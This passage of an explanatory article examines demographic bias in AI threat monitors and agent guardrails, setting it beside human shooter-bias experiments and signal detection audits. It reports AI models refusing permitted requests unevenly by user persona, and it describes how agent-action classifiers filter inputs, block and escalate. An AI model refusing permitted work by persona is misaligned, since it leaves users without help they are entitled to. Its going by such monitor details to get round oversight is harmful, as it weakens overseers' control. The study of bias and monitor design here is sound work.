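# Demographic Bias in AI Threat Monitors and Agent Guardrails

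## What do AI threat monitors do, and what is a demographic cue?

An AI threat monitor, or monitor, is an AI system that judges whether a message, a user, a person described in a text or an action by another AI system is a threat. Companies that run chatbots use monitors on them. Companies that sell AI agents (language models that run commands, edit files and browse the web for a user) have begun to use monitors to approve actions that a person used to approve. A flag is a verdict of "threat" or "unsafe". It may only be logged, but it may also stop a reply halfway, close an account or send a conversation to a human reviewer, who can refer the most serious cases to the police.

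A demographic cue is anything in the input that signals a person's social group. The cue is explicit if the text names the group, and implicit if dialect, a first name or writing style suggests it.

Psychologists studying the decision to shoot have asked whether people making a split-second judgment are more likely to wrongly see a gun in a man's hand when he is Black. The similar question for an AI threat monitor is whether a demographic cue makes it more likely to flag a harmless input when the rest of the input stays the same.

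### One harmless message

A user might ask a chatbot, "I'm Muslim and my mosque is setting off fireworks for Eid. How far back should the crowd stand?" The message is harmless, but it mentions a religion, a crowd and explosives. The sequence of checks described here is a composite, because companies run different ones.

The message first reaches a guard model, a monitor trained to label another model's inputs or outputs. The other model has not replied yet, so the guard receives only the message and any earlier turns that the developer passes along. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard for inputs, lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as actions that a verdict at this stage can trigger.

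Guard models return different labels. Llama Guard, Meta's widely used guard model, returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode treats that label as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, so if the guard labeled the fireworks message "controversial", one product could flag it and another could let it through.

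OpenAI's free moderation model gives more detailed output. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, it returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of thirteen categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war movie is flagged and gets a violence score of 0.86. This result is correct by the category's definition, which covers anything that depicts death or injury, but the frame doesn't threaten anyone. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

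If the guard lets the message through, the assistant either answers or refuses. Its training, rather than a separate monitor, leads it to decline some requests, and its reply is ordinary text. But the reply can depend on more than the message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run beside the chat and can trigger extra instructions to the model when they detect, say, an attempt to produce malware. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that accounts assessed as higher risk meet a more conservative boundary on cybersecurity help. Two people can therefore send the same message and only one be refused, because of an earlier judgment about that person's account.

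If the assistant answers with a safety distance, an output guard then checks the answer. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of being unsafe, so the software around it can cut a reply off mid-sentence. The classifiers OpenAI added for its GPT-5.6 models can also intervene while the model is still writing. OpenAI's moderation model, by contrast, returns its scores only when the reply is complete.

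*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that, after training on conventionally structured data, its guard judged the prompt instead of the response. The guard correctly handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and its developers added a second round of training to correct this. If the words "Muslim" and "fireworks" in a prompt raised such a guard's estimate of risk, it could also rate a harmless answer about distances as unsafe.

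The remaining checks cover many exchanges. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparison with fingerprints of known files), which the company applies to content and behavior. When one of these flags an account or a conversation, trained staff read the exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and the person can appeal. Anthropic uses models to summarize individual interactions and then analyze the summaries for account-level concerns, so the word "Muslim" in a conversation may not appear in the summary used for the later analysis.

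OpenAI reserves its last stage, an in-depth investigation under structured criteria, for a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, so the fireworks message should not reach it.

Published figures do not show how often harmless users reach this stage. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Some bans were also for breaches of commercial terms or use from unsupported regions, which have nothing to do with danger.

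### One step by an agent

An agentic guardrail is a monitor that checks the steps an AI agent takes and can block or escalate them. Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is asked to fix a bug and tries to download a sample file from a public website to test its fix. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but a web request like this one goes to a classifier.

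That classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that its arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. A fast filter, set to err toward blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is to block, the classifier checks the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. If it still blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. A wrong block on the sample file therefore leads to a retry, which is much less harmful than a wrongly closed account.

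Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that approves or denies an action and gives its rationale, but this reviewer also receives the main agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which 10,000 actions led to 720 reviews, seven denials and three questions to the user. The snapshot does not show how many of the denials were correct.

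Other guardrails differ in what they return and when they run. The rule-based checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a tool call, block it or send back corrective feedback, and they alert a human once the agent has used up its retries. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) judges the whole run once, just before the agent replies, because a check after every call would slow the agent down. Some agentic guardrails are now on by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this change for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 2026.

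### Four outcomes and a base rate

A real threat that the monitor flags is a hit, and one it doesn't flag is a miss. A harmless case that it flags is a false alarm, and one it doesn't flag is a correct pass. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so the two rates have different denominators.

Claude Code provides an example. On 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4%. On 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions, the classifier missed 17%, a hit rate of 83%. That rate is imprecise because a single action changes it by about two points. Anthropic drew the two samples separately, so they can't be used to calculate the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real threats. The table uses an assumed base rate of one in a thousand.

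| 100,000 agent actions | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 hits | 17 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 false alarms | 99,500 correct passes | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

More than four in five flags here are false alarms, even though the monitor flags only one harmless action in 250. If the base rate rose to one in a hundred, the same monitor would produce 830 hits and 396 false alarms, so about a third of its flags would be false.

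Base rates also make raw comparisons between groups misleading. If messages that mention one group draw twice as many flags as messages that mention another, the monitor may be biased, or the sample may contain more real threats that mention the first group. A test for shooter bias therefore compares harmless cases with the cue to harmless cases without it, ideally using minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the cue. Even then, a higher false alarm rate could come from a lower threshold for flagging or from a poorer ability to tell threats from harmless cases. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as c and d′.

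A monitor's hit rate alone tells us very little about how good it is. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one routine permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. That difference is large and matters for safety, but because every planted command was dangerous, a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

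### Where the cue sits

A demographic cue can come from what a message is about. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, took sentences from the public web that mention genders or regions of origin and gave them to three guard models as if a user had typed them. The guards received no information about the writers, so the mention was the only demographic cue.

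The author's dialect can also be a cue, as can a profile that comes with the request. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) opened each conversation with a short biography of the user, then asked for something the model sometimes refuses to provide, such as an explanation of how people cheat on tests. Some biographies stated the user's ethnicity or politics. Others gave only a very implicit cue, the user's favorite football team.

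The cue can also be about a third person who never uses the system. For example, a school official might paste an incident report into a chatbot and ask how dangerous the student in it is, and the student's name might suggest an ethnicity. Finally, the cue can be a label on an AI agent, as when the reviewer learns that the command awaiting approval came from a model built by a certain company or in a certain country. Such a label is group membership only in an extended sense, but it can affect a monitor in the same way.

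(The fireworks message mixes two of these. It mentions a religion and identifies the author by it, and a careful test would take the two apart.)

Pooling results from all four places into one finding about "biased monitors" would be a mistake, partly because the group being discussed is sometimes relevant to the classification. OpenAI defines hate as content directed at groups such as races or religions, and classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment. Replacing a race with chess players in a hostile sentence should therefore change the category, but changing the author's dialect should not.

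A cue can also affect a monitor only if the monitor receives it. A guard that gets one message at a time does not receive a profile. If an agent names its maker in its own prose, that statement reaches the reviewer in Codex but not the classifier in Claude Code, because the classifier is never given the agent's prose.

Demographic cues probably affect verdicts in different ways. Stranisci and colleagues found that two of their three guard models agreed moderately with a plain blocklist of sexual vocabulary, which suggests that those models react to particular words. Li and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 inferred a user's likely politics from the biography, which a blocklist could not do. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that its moderation model may have a "counterfactual bias" toward demographic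 attributes. To reduce it, the company trained on template sentences whose subject is either a group or an object. Because these templates address named groups, they offer no obvious help to a speaker of African American English who has not named one.

For agents, *StepGuard* (2026) comes closest to showing the kind of error to look for. Its analysis of a guard's mistakes found that the guard could put too much weight on sensitive tools or a suspicious context, and too little on what the agent did and whether anyone had authorized it. Tools are not a demographic cue, so researchers would need to test separately whether a maker's name can mislead a guard in the same way.

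### Why a refusal is only a rough stand-in for a flag

Outsiders can count a chatbot's refusals but usually can't see what a company's monitors flag. Li and colleagues therefore measured refusals, and said they did not know what produced them. Refusals are better than nothing as a proxy for flags, but the two don't always match. With OpenAI's moderation switched on, the model still writes its answer as usual, so a message can get both a flag and a helpful reply. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged because it discusses the harmful thing it declines to help with. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026), by contrast, labels a response safe once it detects a refusal.

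Refusals also happen for reasons unrelated to danger. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 refused conservative-leaning political requests 76% of the time for liberal personas and 44% of the time for conservative ones. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative personas and 40% of the time for liberal ones. Users don't become more dangerous by asking for arguments they disagree with. On requests for censored or illegal information, where a refusal looks most like a threat judgment, the persona's stated politics made no significant difference.

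Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Li and colleagues counted refusals both with a language model that recognized evasive answers and with a stricter search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Personas of minors got the fewest stock refusals, but the tested model changed the subject instead. Searching only for stock phrases would therefore have made it look unusually accommodating to children.

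Refusals are even harder to count in newer models. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the rate of safe completion, which is how often the response and any actions stay within policy. A model can stay within policy by answering but leaving out the dangerous details. If a demographic cue made such a model more cautious, the user might get a less detailed answer instead of a refusal. OpenAI also ran its evaluations without the surrounding safeguards, so even a perfect count of refusals in them would exclude anything the guard models would have blocked.

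## What did the human shooter-bias experiments find?

In the human experiments, people under time pressure tend to need less evidence to "shoot" a Black man than a White man, which psychologists call shooter bias. The average effect is small, and trained police officers often show it only in their reaction times. Every response is a press of one of two buttons, so responses are easier to count than a chatbot's refusals.

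### The video-game task

In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers in the Bronx fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant who had reached into his pocket, and killed him. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, asked whether the officers would have responded differently to a White man. An experiment can't answer that for a single case, so they built a simple video game to test whether race affects such decisions in general.

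Each trial begins with one to four empty scenes, such as a park or a hotel entrance, each shown for half a second to a second. A man then appears in the last scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object (a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet). The player must press "shoot" if he is holding a gun and "don't shoot" if he isn't. In the first study, players had 850 milliseconds to respond. The game then shows whether the choice was correct and updates the score.

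Ten Black and ten White men posed for the pictures, and each appeared twice with a gun and twice without. Race therefore gave no information about whether a man was armed, and a player could get a perfect score by looking only at the object. (The Black and White targets were different people, so these were not strict minimal pairs.)

Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for not shooting an armed one, the larger penalty reflecting the risk that an armed attacker would kill an officer who didn't shoot. With these payoffs, a player who always shot would lose 5 points a trial on average, and one who never shot would lose 17.5. Some readiness to shoot therefore makes sense in this game, so the evidence for bias is the difference between Black and White targets.

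The 40 students in the first study had 850 milliseconds to respond. They made few errors, and race mainly affected their speed. On average, they were faster to shoot an armed Black man (544 milliseconds) than an armed White man (554), but slower to press "don't shoot" for an unarmed Black man (634) than for an unarmed White man (623).

A second study cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds, and the racial difference appeared in errors instead of speed. The 39 students in the analysis shot about 16% of the unarmed Black targets and 12% of the unarmed White ones. They failed to shoot 7% of the armed Black targets and 12% of the armed White ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was almost identical, at 2.48 for Black targets and 2.47 for White targets, but their criterion (c) was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for White ones. A criterion of zero means no preference for either button, and a negative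 criterion means a preference for shooting. The students could tell guns from other objects about equally well whether the target was Black or White, but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man.

However, the difference in false alarms was significant only when Correll and colleagues excluded six pictures, as they did in the analysis they reported. The other results held with the pictures included. More than 90% of the students shot the unarmed Black target in one of the six, and the other five also caused unusually many errors. In one picture, a stripe on the man's shorts could pass for a gun. An audit that tests an AI monitor with a few dozen prompts could have the same problem if one or two of them are odd.

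The bias did not seem to require personal hostility. In a third study, of 45 students, it correlated with how strongly participants thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent (0.37), but hardly at all with their own prejudice (0.14) or their own belief in the stereotype (0.05). A fourth study found similar bias in 25 Black and 21 White adults in Denver. Correll and colleagues concluded that knowing the stereotype may be enough to produce the bias. Harder (2020), in *Modeling Decision Processes in the Use of Lethal Force*, warns that the correlation came from a small sample and was one of many the researchers tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, but notes that a 2006 study replicated it.

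### The weapon identification task

In Keith Payne's weapon identification task, published in 2001, a Black or White face appears for 200 milliseconds before a gun or a hand tool replaces it. Participants identify the object but don't decide whether to shoot. Payne found that people recognized guns faster after a Black face and tools faster after a White face. In a second study, participants identified tools more accurately after a White face than after a Black one.

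Payne analyzed the errors with process dissociation, a method that separates control from automatic bias. Suppose control succeeds with probability C, and the person then responds correctly. When control fails, the person says "gun" with probability A, whatever the object is. The hit rate is then C + (1 − C)A and the false alarm rate is (1 − C)A, so the hit rate minus the false alarm rate is C. If someone calls 90% of guns and 20% of tools a gun, C is 0.7 and A is about 0.67. In a biased person, A is higher after a Black face than after a White face.

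*Best laid plans* (2002) used this method to study time pressure and instructions. Hurried participants relied more on the stereotype because they had less control over their responses, so the automatic bias could affect them more often. Drawing attention to race increased the automatic bias, even in participants who were trying to avoid using race. Laukenmann's dissertation on the task describes the basic effect as reliably replicated but its mechanism as still disputed.

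### Police officers and civilians

Most participants in the early studies were students, who have no training in when to shoot. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) tested 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states and 127 civilians from the areas the Denver officers served on the video game. They then repeated the test with the shorter time limit on 31 more Denver officers and 45 civilians.

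| Group and time limit | c, Black targets | c, White targets | d′, Black targets | d′, White targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians, 850 ms | −0.087 | −0.026 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Denver officers, 850 ms | −0.032 | 0.006 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Officers from 14 states, 850 ms | 0.014 | 0.009 | 3.42 | 3.43 |
| Civilians, 630 ms | −0.302 | −0.185 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Denver officers, 630 ms | −0.072 | −0.122 | 2.39 | 2.17 |

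Officers were clearly better than civilians at telling armed men from unarmed ones at both time limits. Their criterion for shooting (c) also differed less by race, but the evidence that they were less biased than civilians is weaker. The overall test of whether the race gap in c differed among the three groups was not significant at 850 milliseconds (p = 0.16) and narrowly missed the usual cutoff at 630 milliseconds (p = 0.059).

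Officers showed about as much bias as civilians in their reaction times. With the longer time limit, Denver officers took 16 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed White man, and civilians took 14 milliseconds longer. Officers seem to have had the same difficulty with these targets but to have corrected for it before pressing a button.

Correll and colleagues suspected that training explained this, so they had 58 students play the game twice on each of two days. The race gap in the criterion disappeared in the second round each day, but returned at the start of the second day. The gap in reaction times remained throughout. Fifteen minutes of play is a poor substitute for police training, which in Denver included 72 hours with weapons.

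Experience can also make the bias worse. Harder describes work by Jessica Sim and colleagues in which patrol officers showed no bias, but officers from gang and street crime units showed more bias than civilians. Sim and colleagues also found greater bias in civilians who had practiced on a version of the game in which Black targets were more often armed. A monitor might learn a similar association if most of the training examples that mention a group are threats.

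### The size of the effect

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin, psychologists at the University of Illinois, combined 42 studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). They report the effects in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Faster to shoot armed Black targets | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Slower not to shoot unarmed Black targets | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
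| Lower criterion for Black targets | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |

All three effects are small. The criterion effect is the largest but the least certain, because its interval almost reaches zero. These overall findings don't include false alarms, the errors that matter most to a person wrongly judged a threat. But Mekawi and Bresin report that in states with permissive gun laws, participants had a higher false alarm rate and a lower criterion for Black targets than for White ones. States differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the laws caused the difference.

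Most of this research compares Black and White men in the United States. Marleen Stelter and colleagues (2023) instead compared White targets with men of stereotypically Arab appearance. They found no significant difference in bias between police and civilians, and could not confirm that the bias came from stereotypes. A man's appearance is a different cue from a stated religion, so we can't use the study to predict how a monitor would treat the words "I'm Muslim".

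### What race changes in the decision

Signal detection theory treats a decision as a single reading of the evidence, which a person compares with a threshold. It leaves out time, so it can't explain why the bias moves from reaction times to errors when the deadline gets shorter. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) instead uses the drift diffusion model, in which a person takes in noisy samples of evidence one after another until the total reaches a boundary for "shoot" or one for "don't shoot".

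The model has four main parameters. The starting point, β, is 0.5 if the person starts halfway between the boundaries and higher if they start closer to "shoot". The distance between the boundaries, α, sets how much evidence a decision requires. The drift rate, δ, is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time, positive if the object looks like a gun and negative if it doesn't. The last parameter is the time taken by everything else, such as moving a finger.

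Race could in principle affect any of these. But widening the gap between the boundaries makes both decisions slower and more accurate, so it can't explain why people are quicker to shoot one group and slower to decide not to shoot them. Pleskac and colleagues argue that only the starting point or the drift rate could plausibly produce that pattern. The boundaries do explain the effect of the deadline, because people with less time settle for less evidence and make more errors.

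The false alarm rate alone can't distinguish these two explanations. With the noise set to one unit, the probability of shooting is (1 − e^(−2δβα)) / (1 − e^(−2δα)). If an unarmed man holding a wallet produces a drift rate (δ) of −2, the boundaries are 1 apart (α) and the starting point (β) is 0.5, the false alarm rate is 12%. The rate rises to 17% if the wallet looks slightly more like a gun, so that the drift rate is −1.6, but also if the wallet looks the same and the starting point moves to 0.575. Reaction times help to separate the two explanations, because a shift in the starting point most affects the fastest decisions.

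Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, fitted the model to civilians and sworn officers. In civilians, race changed the drift rate, which suggests that it affected how they read the object. In officers, race changed the starting point but not the drift rate, and their final decisions showed no race bias. Either process could therefore have produced the lower criterion in the earlier studies. A lower criterion in a monitor would be just as ambiguous, because the monitor might start closer to a threat judgment when a particular group is involved, or it might rate the same words as more threatening.

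The usual explanation for the change in drift rate is that people associate Black men with danger. Harder tested this by asking participants to rate how threatening Black and White faces looked, then giving them the shooting task 3 to 15 days later. Fitting the diffusion model again showed racial bias, but the participants' threat ratings did not explain it. Harder suggests that the cause may be how people process information rather than how they feel about the faces.

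### Dangerous settings, dispatch calls and simulators

The race effect depends on the background of the picture. In *Dangerous enough*, Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010) placed the same targets in front of either neutral scenes or scenes of dilapidated buildings and graffiti. In neutral scenes, 55 students had a criterion of −0.109 for Black targets and 0.037 for White ones, where a lower criterion means greater readiness to shoot. In dangerous scenes, the criteria were −0.095 and −0.063, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap shrank because the students became readier to shoot White men, while the criterion for Black targets barely changed. Equal treatment of two groups is therefore not always an improvement, because a monitor can achieve it by flagging members of both groups too readily. Later studies of neighborhood have had mixed results.

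Joseph Cesario, a psychologist at Michigan State University, objects more broadly that the task leaves out information that real officers have, such as what dispatchers tell them. Using a database of police shootings, Cesario, Johnson and colleagues estimate that officers had some information from dispatch in 64% of cases. They estimate that officers had been told whether the suspect was armed in 55% of cases and knew the suspect's race in 29%. When the researchers told participants the target's race in advance, the bias disappeared in both civilians and officers.

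That result is hard to reconcile with *Best laid plans*, in which drawing attention to race made the bias worse. The tasks differed, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who learn the target's race early have time to control the stereotype. Dispatch information can also be wrong. The officer who killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice in 2014 was responding to a report of a gun, but Rice had an airsoft pistol.

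On Hsu's podcast, Cesario went further than these experiments and argued that there is no widespread racial bias in real police shootings, and that officers' decisions depend on the criminal context, not on race. Cesario accepted that other uses of force, such as tasering, do show bias.

One reply is that artificial experiments can vary race by itself, while on the street a suspect's race is tied up with neighborhood, poverty and crime. Correll and colleagues defend experiments on this ground as a supplement to field studies. Also, in about a third of the shootings in the dispatch figures, officers had no recorded information of this kind. These replies support the claim that race *can* affect the decision to shoot, but they don't show how often it does on patrol.

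Researchers have also tried to make the task more realistic. *Racial and ethnic bias in decisions to shoot* questioned the use of buttons and still images and tested participants in high-fidelity simulations. Lois James, Stephen James and Bryan Vila reported in 2016 that police officers in a video simulator were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, which is the opposite of shooter bias. The officers may have worried more about the consequences of shooting a Black person, or may have known what the study was about. In either case, the results may not reflect what they do on patrol.

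A larger simulator study, *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, 2025), found bias against Black suspects, but only in some encounters. It used scenarios such as a traffic stop, in which the suspect either complied or did not. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reports in a critical review, *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (Replication Index, 2025), that the 659 Milwaukee officers were about 1.5 times as likely to mistakenly shoot an unarmed Black suspect as an unarmed White one when the encounter was ambiguous and the suspect was not antagonistic. The interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In this study, the difference came from how officers accumulated evidence once the suspect produced an object.

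Officers in that study showed a race effect in a realistic setting, which counts against the view that the original result is only a product of button-pressing. But the effect appeared only in ambiguous encounters, which supports Cesario's point that context matters a great deal.

Cesario's critique is a weaker objection to comparing the experiments with AI monitors than to comparing them with police work. An officer usually knows why they were called and can watch how a person behaves. A guard model that receives one message may have no other information, so in some ways it is more like a student playing the video game.

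### What a matching result in a machine would look like

A close match to the human results would have these features:

- The monitor's criterion is lower for one group.
- Its sensitivity is similar for both groups.
- The gap between the groups is widest for ambiguous inputs, and small or absent when the input is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous.

Time pressure has no clear counterpart in a language model. A student with 630 milliseconds to respond may not have time to look properly at the man's hand, but a model has the whole message before it gives a verdict. Limiting how much a monitor can reason is perhaps the nearest equivalent, and Claude Code's fast filter answers without writing out any reasoning first. But a short answer is not necessarily a hurried one, so researchers would have to test whether limiting reasoning has a similar effect to time pressure.

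The scores that some monitors return are a closer counterpart to reaction times. A demographic cue might raise a harmless message's score from 0.2 to 0.4 without triggering a flag, much as officers took longer to decide about unarmed Black men but still made the right choice. If a developer later lowered the threshold to 0.3, the same message would be flagged only when it contained the cue.

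## How can a biased threshold be told apart from poor discrimination?

A higher false alarm rate for one group can come from a lower criterion (c) or from poorer sensitivity (d′). Telling these apart requires the hit rate as well as the false alarm rate. Signal detection theory provides formulas for calculating c and d′ from the two rates.

### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Suppose a monitor scores every message by how threatening it looks. The scores of harmless messages form a bell curve, and the scores of real threats form a second one with a higher average. The curves overlap because some harmless messages score higher than some real threats. The monitor flags every message that scores above a cut-off.

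The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves have the same standard deviation, which it uses as the unit, and puts zero halfway between the two peaks. The peaks are d′ apart, so threats center on d′/2 and harmless messages on −d′/2. The cut-off is at c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same set-up for a memory test, with old and new items in place of threats and harmless messages.

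The hit rate (H) is the share of the threat curve above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate (FA) is the share of the harmless curve above it:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The function z does the reverse. It takes a share and returns the point on the curve that has that share below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d′:

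d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A guard model usually applies the same numerical threshold to every message. But if a demographic cue adds the same amount to every score, both of that group's curves move up together, and c falls exactly as it would if someone had lowered the threshold. The term "a biased threshold" therefore has to cover both cases.

### Three groups

Imagine that an audit of one monitor produces these results for three groups:

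| Group | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.282 | −1.645 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.645 | −1.282 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.036 | −1.282 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

The monitor wrongly flags one in ten messages from harmless users in both group B and group C, twice the rate for group A. The causes differ between B and C. In group B, the monitor distinguishes harmful from harmless messages as well as it does in group A but flags messages more readily, much as the students in the shooting game shot more readily at Black targets. In group C, its threshold is close to group A's, but it is worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless messages.

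Raising the cut-off for group B by 0.36 would give it exactly group A's results, halving its false alarms but lowering its hit rate from 95% to 90%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The same approach works badly for group C, because a cut-off high enough to bring its false alarms down to 5% would also lower its hit rate from 85% to 75%, so the monitor would miss a quarter of the real threats. Group C needs a monitor that is better at telling its real threats from its harmless messages, perhaps one trained on more of the group's messages. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that check other AI systems' work, calling for a more capable model when sensitivity is poor and recalibration when the criterion is bad.

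Accuracy can hide the difference between groups A and B. If half the test messages are threats, the monitor is right 92.5% of the time in both groups, even though it makes twice as many false alarms in group B. If only 5% are threats, the same monitor's accuracy is 94.8% for group A and 90.3% for group B. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can verify a claimed location, rejects raw accuracy because it depends on the mix of true and false claims, which was set by the researchers' sampling. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies judging building damage from pictures, notes that a model can raise its accuracy on a test set full of dangerous buildings just by calling more buildings dangerous.

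### Audits without true labels

Both formulas need H and FA, which can't be calculated without knowing which messages were real threats. An auditor with only a log of flags sees just the share of messages flagged, which is pH + (1 − p)FA, where p is the base rate of threats. If 5% of each group's messages are threats, the monitor flags about 9% of group A's messages and 14% of group B's. But it would also flag 14% of group A's messages if 11% of them were threats, so the auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the monitor is biased.

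An audit that uses only harmless prompts can at least measure FA, but it can't separate d′ from c. A false alarm rate of 10% determines only the sum d′/2 + c, which is 1.28 for both group B and group C. The audit can show that harmless users in one group face more false alarms, which may be the most important thing to know about those users, but it can't show which remedy to try.

Even with labels, c depends on the test set. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so it can't be compared across benchmarks. An auditor who tests group A with obvious threats and group B with subtle ones would find a gap caused by the examples, not the groups. Minimal pairs avoid this problem.

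### Perfect scores, unequal curves and ROC curves

If a monitor catches every threat in a test, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual solution is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count, so H becomes (hits + 0.5)/(threats + 1) and FA becomes (false alarms + 0.5)/(harmless cases + 1).

This correction keeps the scores finite but makes them depend on the size of the test. A monitor that makes no errors gets a d′ of 3.6 on 8 threats and 20 harmless messages, and 5.3 on 80 threats and 200 harmless messages. *FearCaut-Qwen* applies the correction equally to hits and false alarms so that it can't bias c, but this works only if the test has about as many threats as harmless cases. On the smaller test, the flawless monitor gets a c of 0.19, which is larger than group A's. A fair comparison between two groups therefore needs the same number of threats and the same number of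 harmless cases in each.

The assumption that both curves have the same spread may also be wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave three small language models thousands of trivia questions and used the probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. Correct answers varied more than incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. The ratio of the two spreads, s, was mostly between 0.5 and 0.85, where 1 would mean equal spreads. If s is the spread of the harmless curve divided by the spread of the threat curve, a measure that allows for this is

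d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

which equals d′ when s is 1. If s were 0.6 for the monitor in the table, group A would score 2.75, group B 2.93 and group C 2.19. So the claim that the monitor discriminates equally well in groups A and B depends partly on the shape of the curves. The claim about group C is safer. The monitor makes more of both kinds of error there than in group A, and moving a threshold can't do that.

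Cacioli's models judged trivia, so the right value of s for a threat monitor is unknown. An auditor can estimate it from the monitor's scores. The auditor moves the cut-off through every possible value and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each one, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Converting both rates to z values turns the curve into a roughly straight line whose slope estimates s. If two groups lie at different points on the same ROC curve, the monitor separates threats from harmless messages equally well in both, whatever the shape of the underlying distributions. If one group's curve lies below the other's, the monitor discriminates less well for that group.

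The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. If the scores for threats and harmless messages have equal spreads, the AUC is 0.98 for group A and 0.95 for group C, and d′ is √2 × z(AUC).

Many guards return only a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", which gives a single point instead of an ROC curve. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gets around this for open-weight models by using the difference between the log probabilities of two possible answers as the score. The models had to tell AI-written German texts from human ones. Several had an AUC below 0.5, which means they tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI-written ones, a problem that the choice of threshold can neither cause nor fix.

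### How many cases an audit needs

Chance can easily produce a gap like the one between groups A and B in a small test. If an auditor uses separate harmless messages for each group, the number needed per group is about

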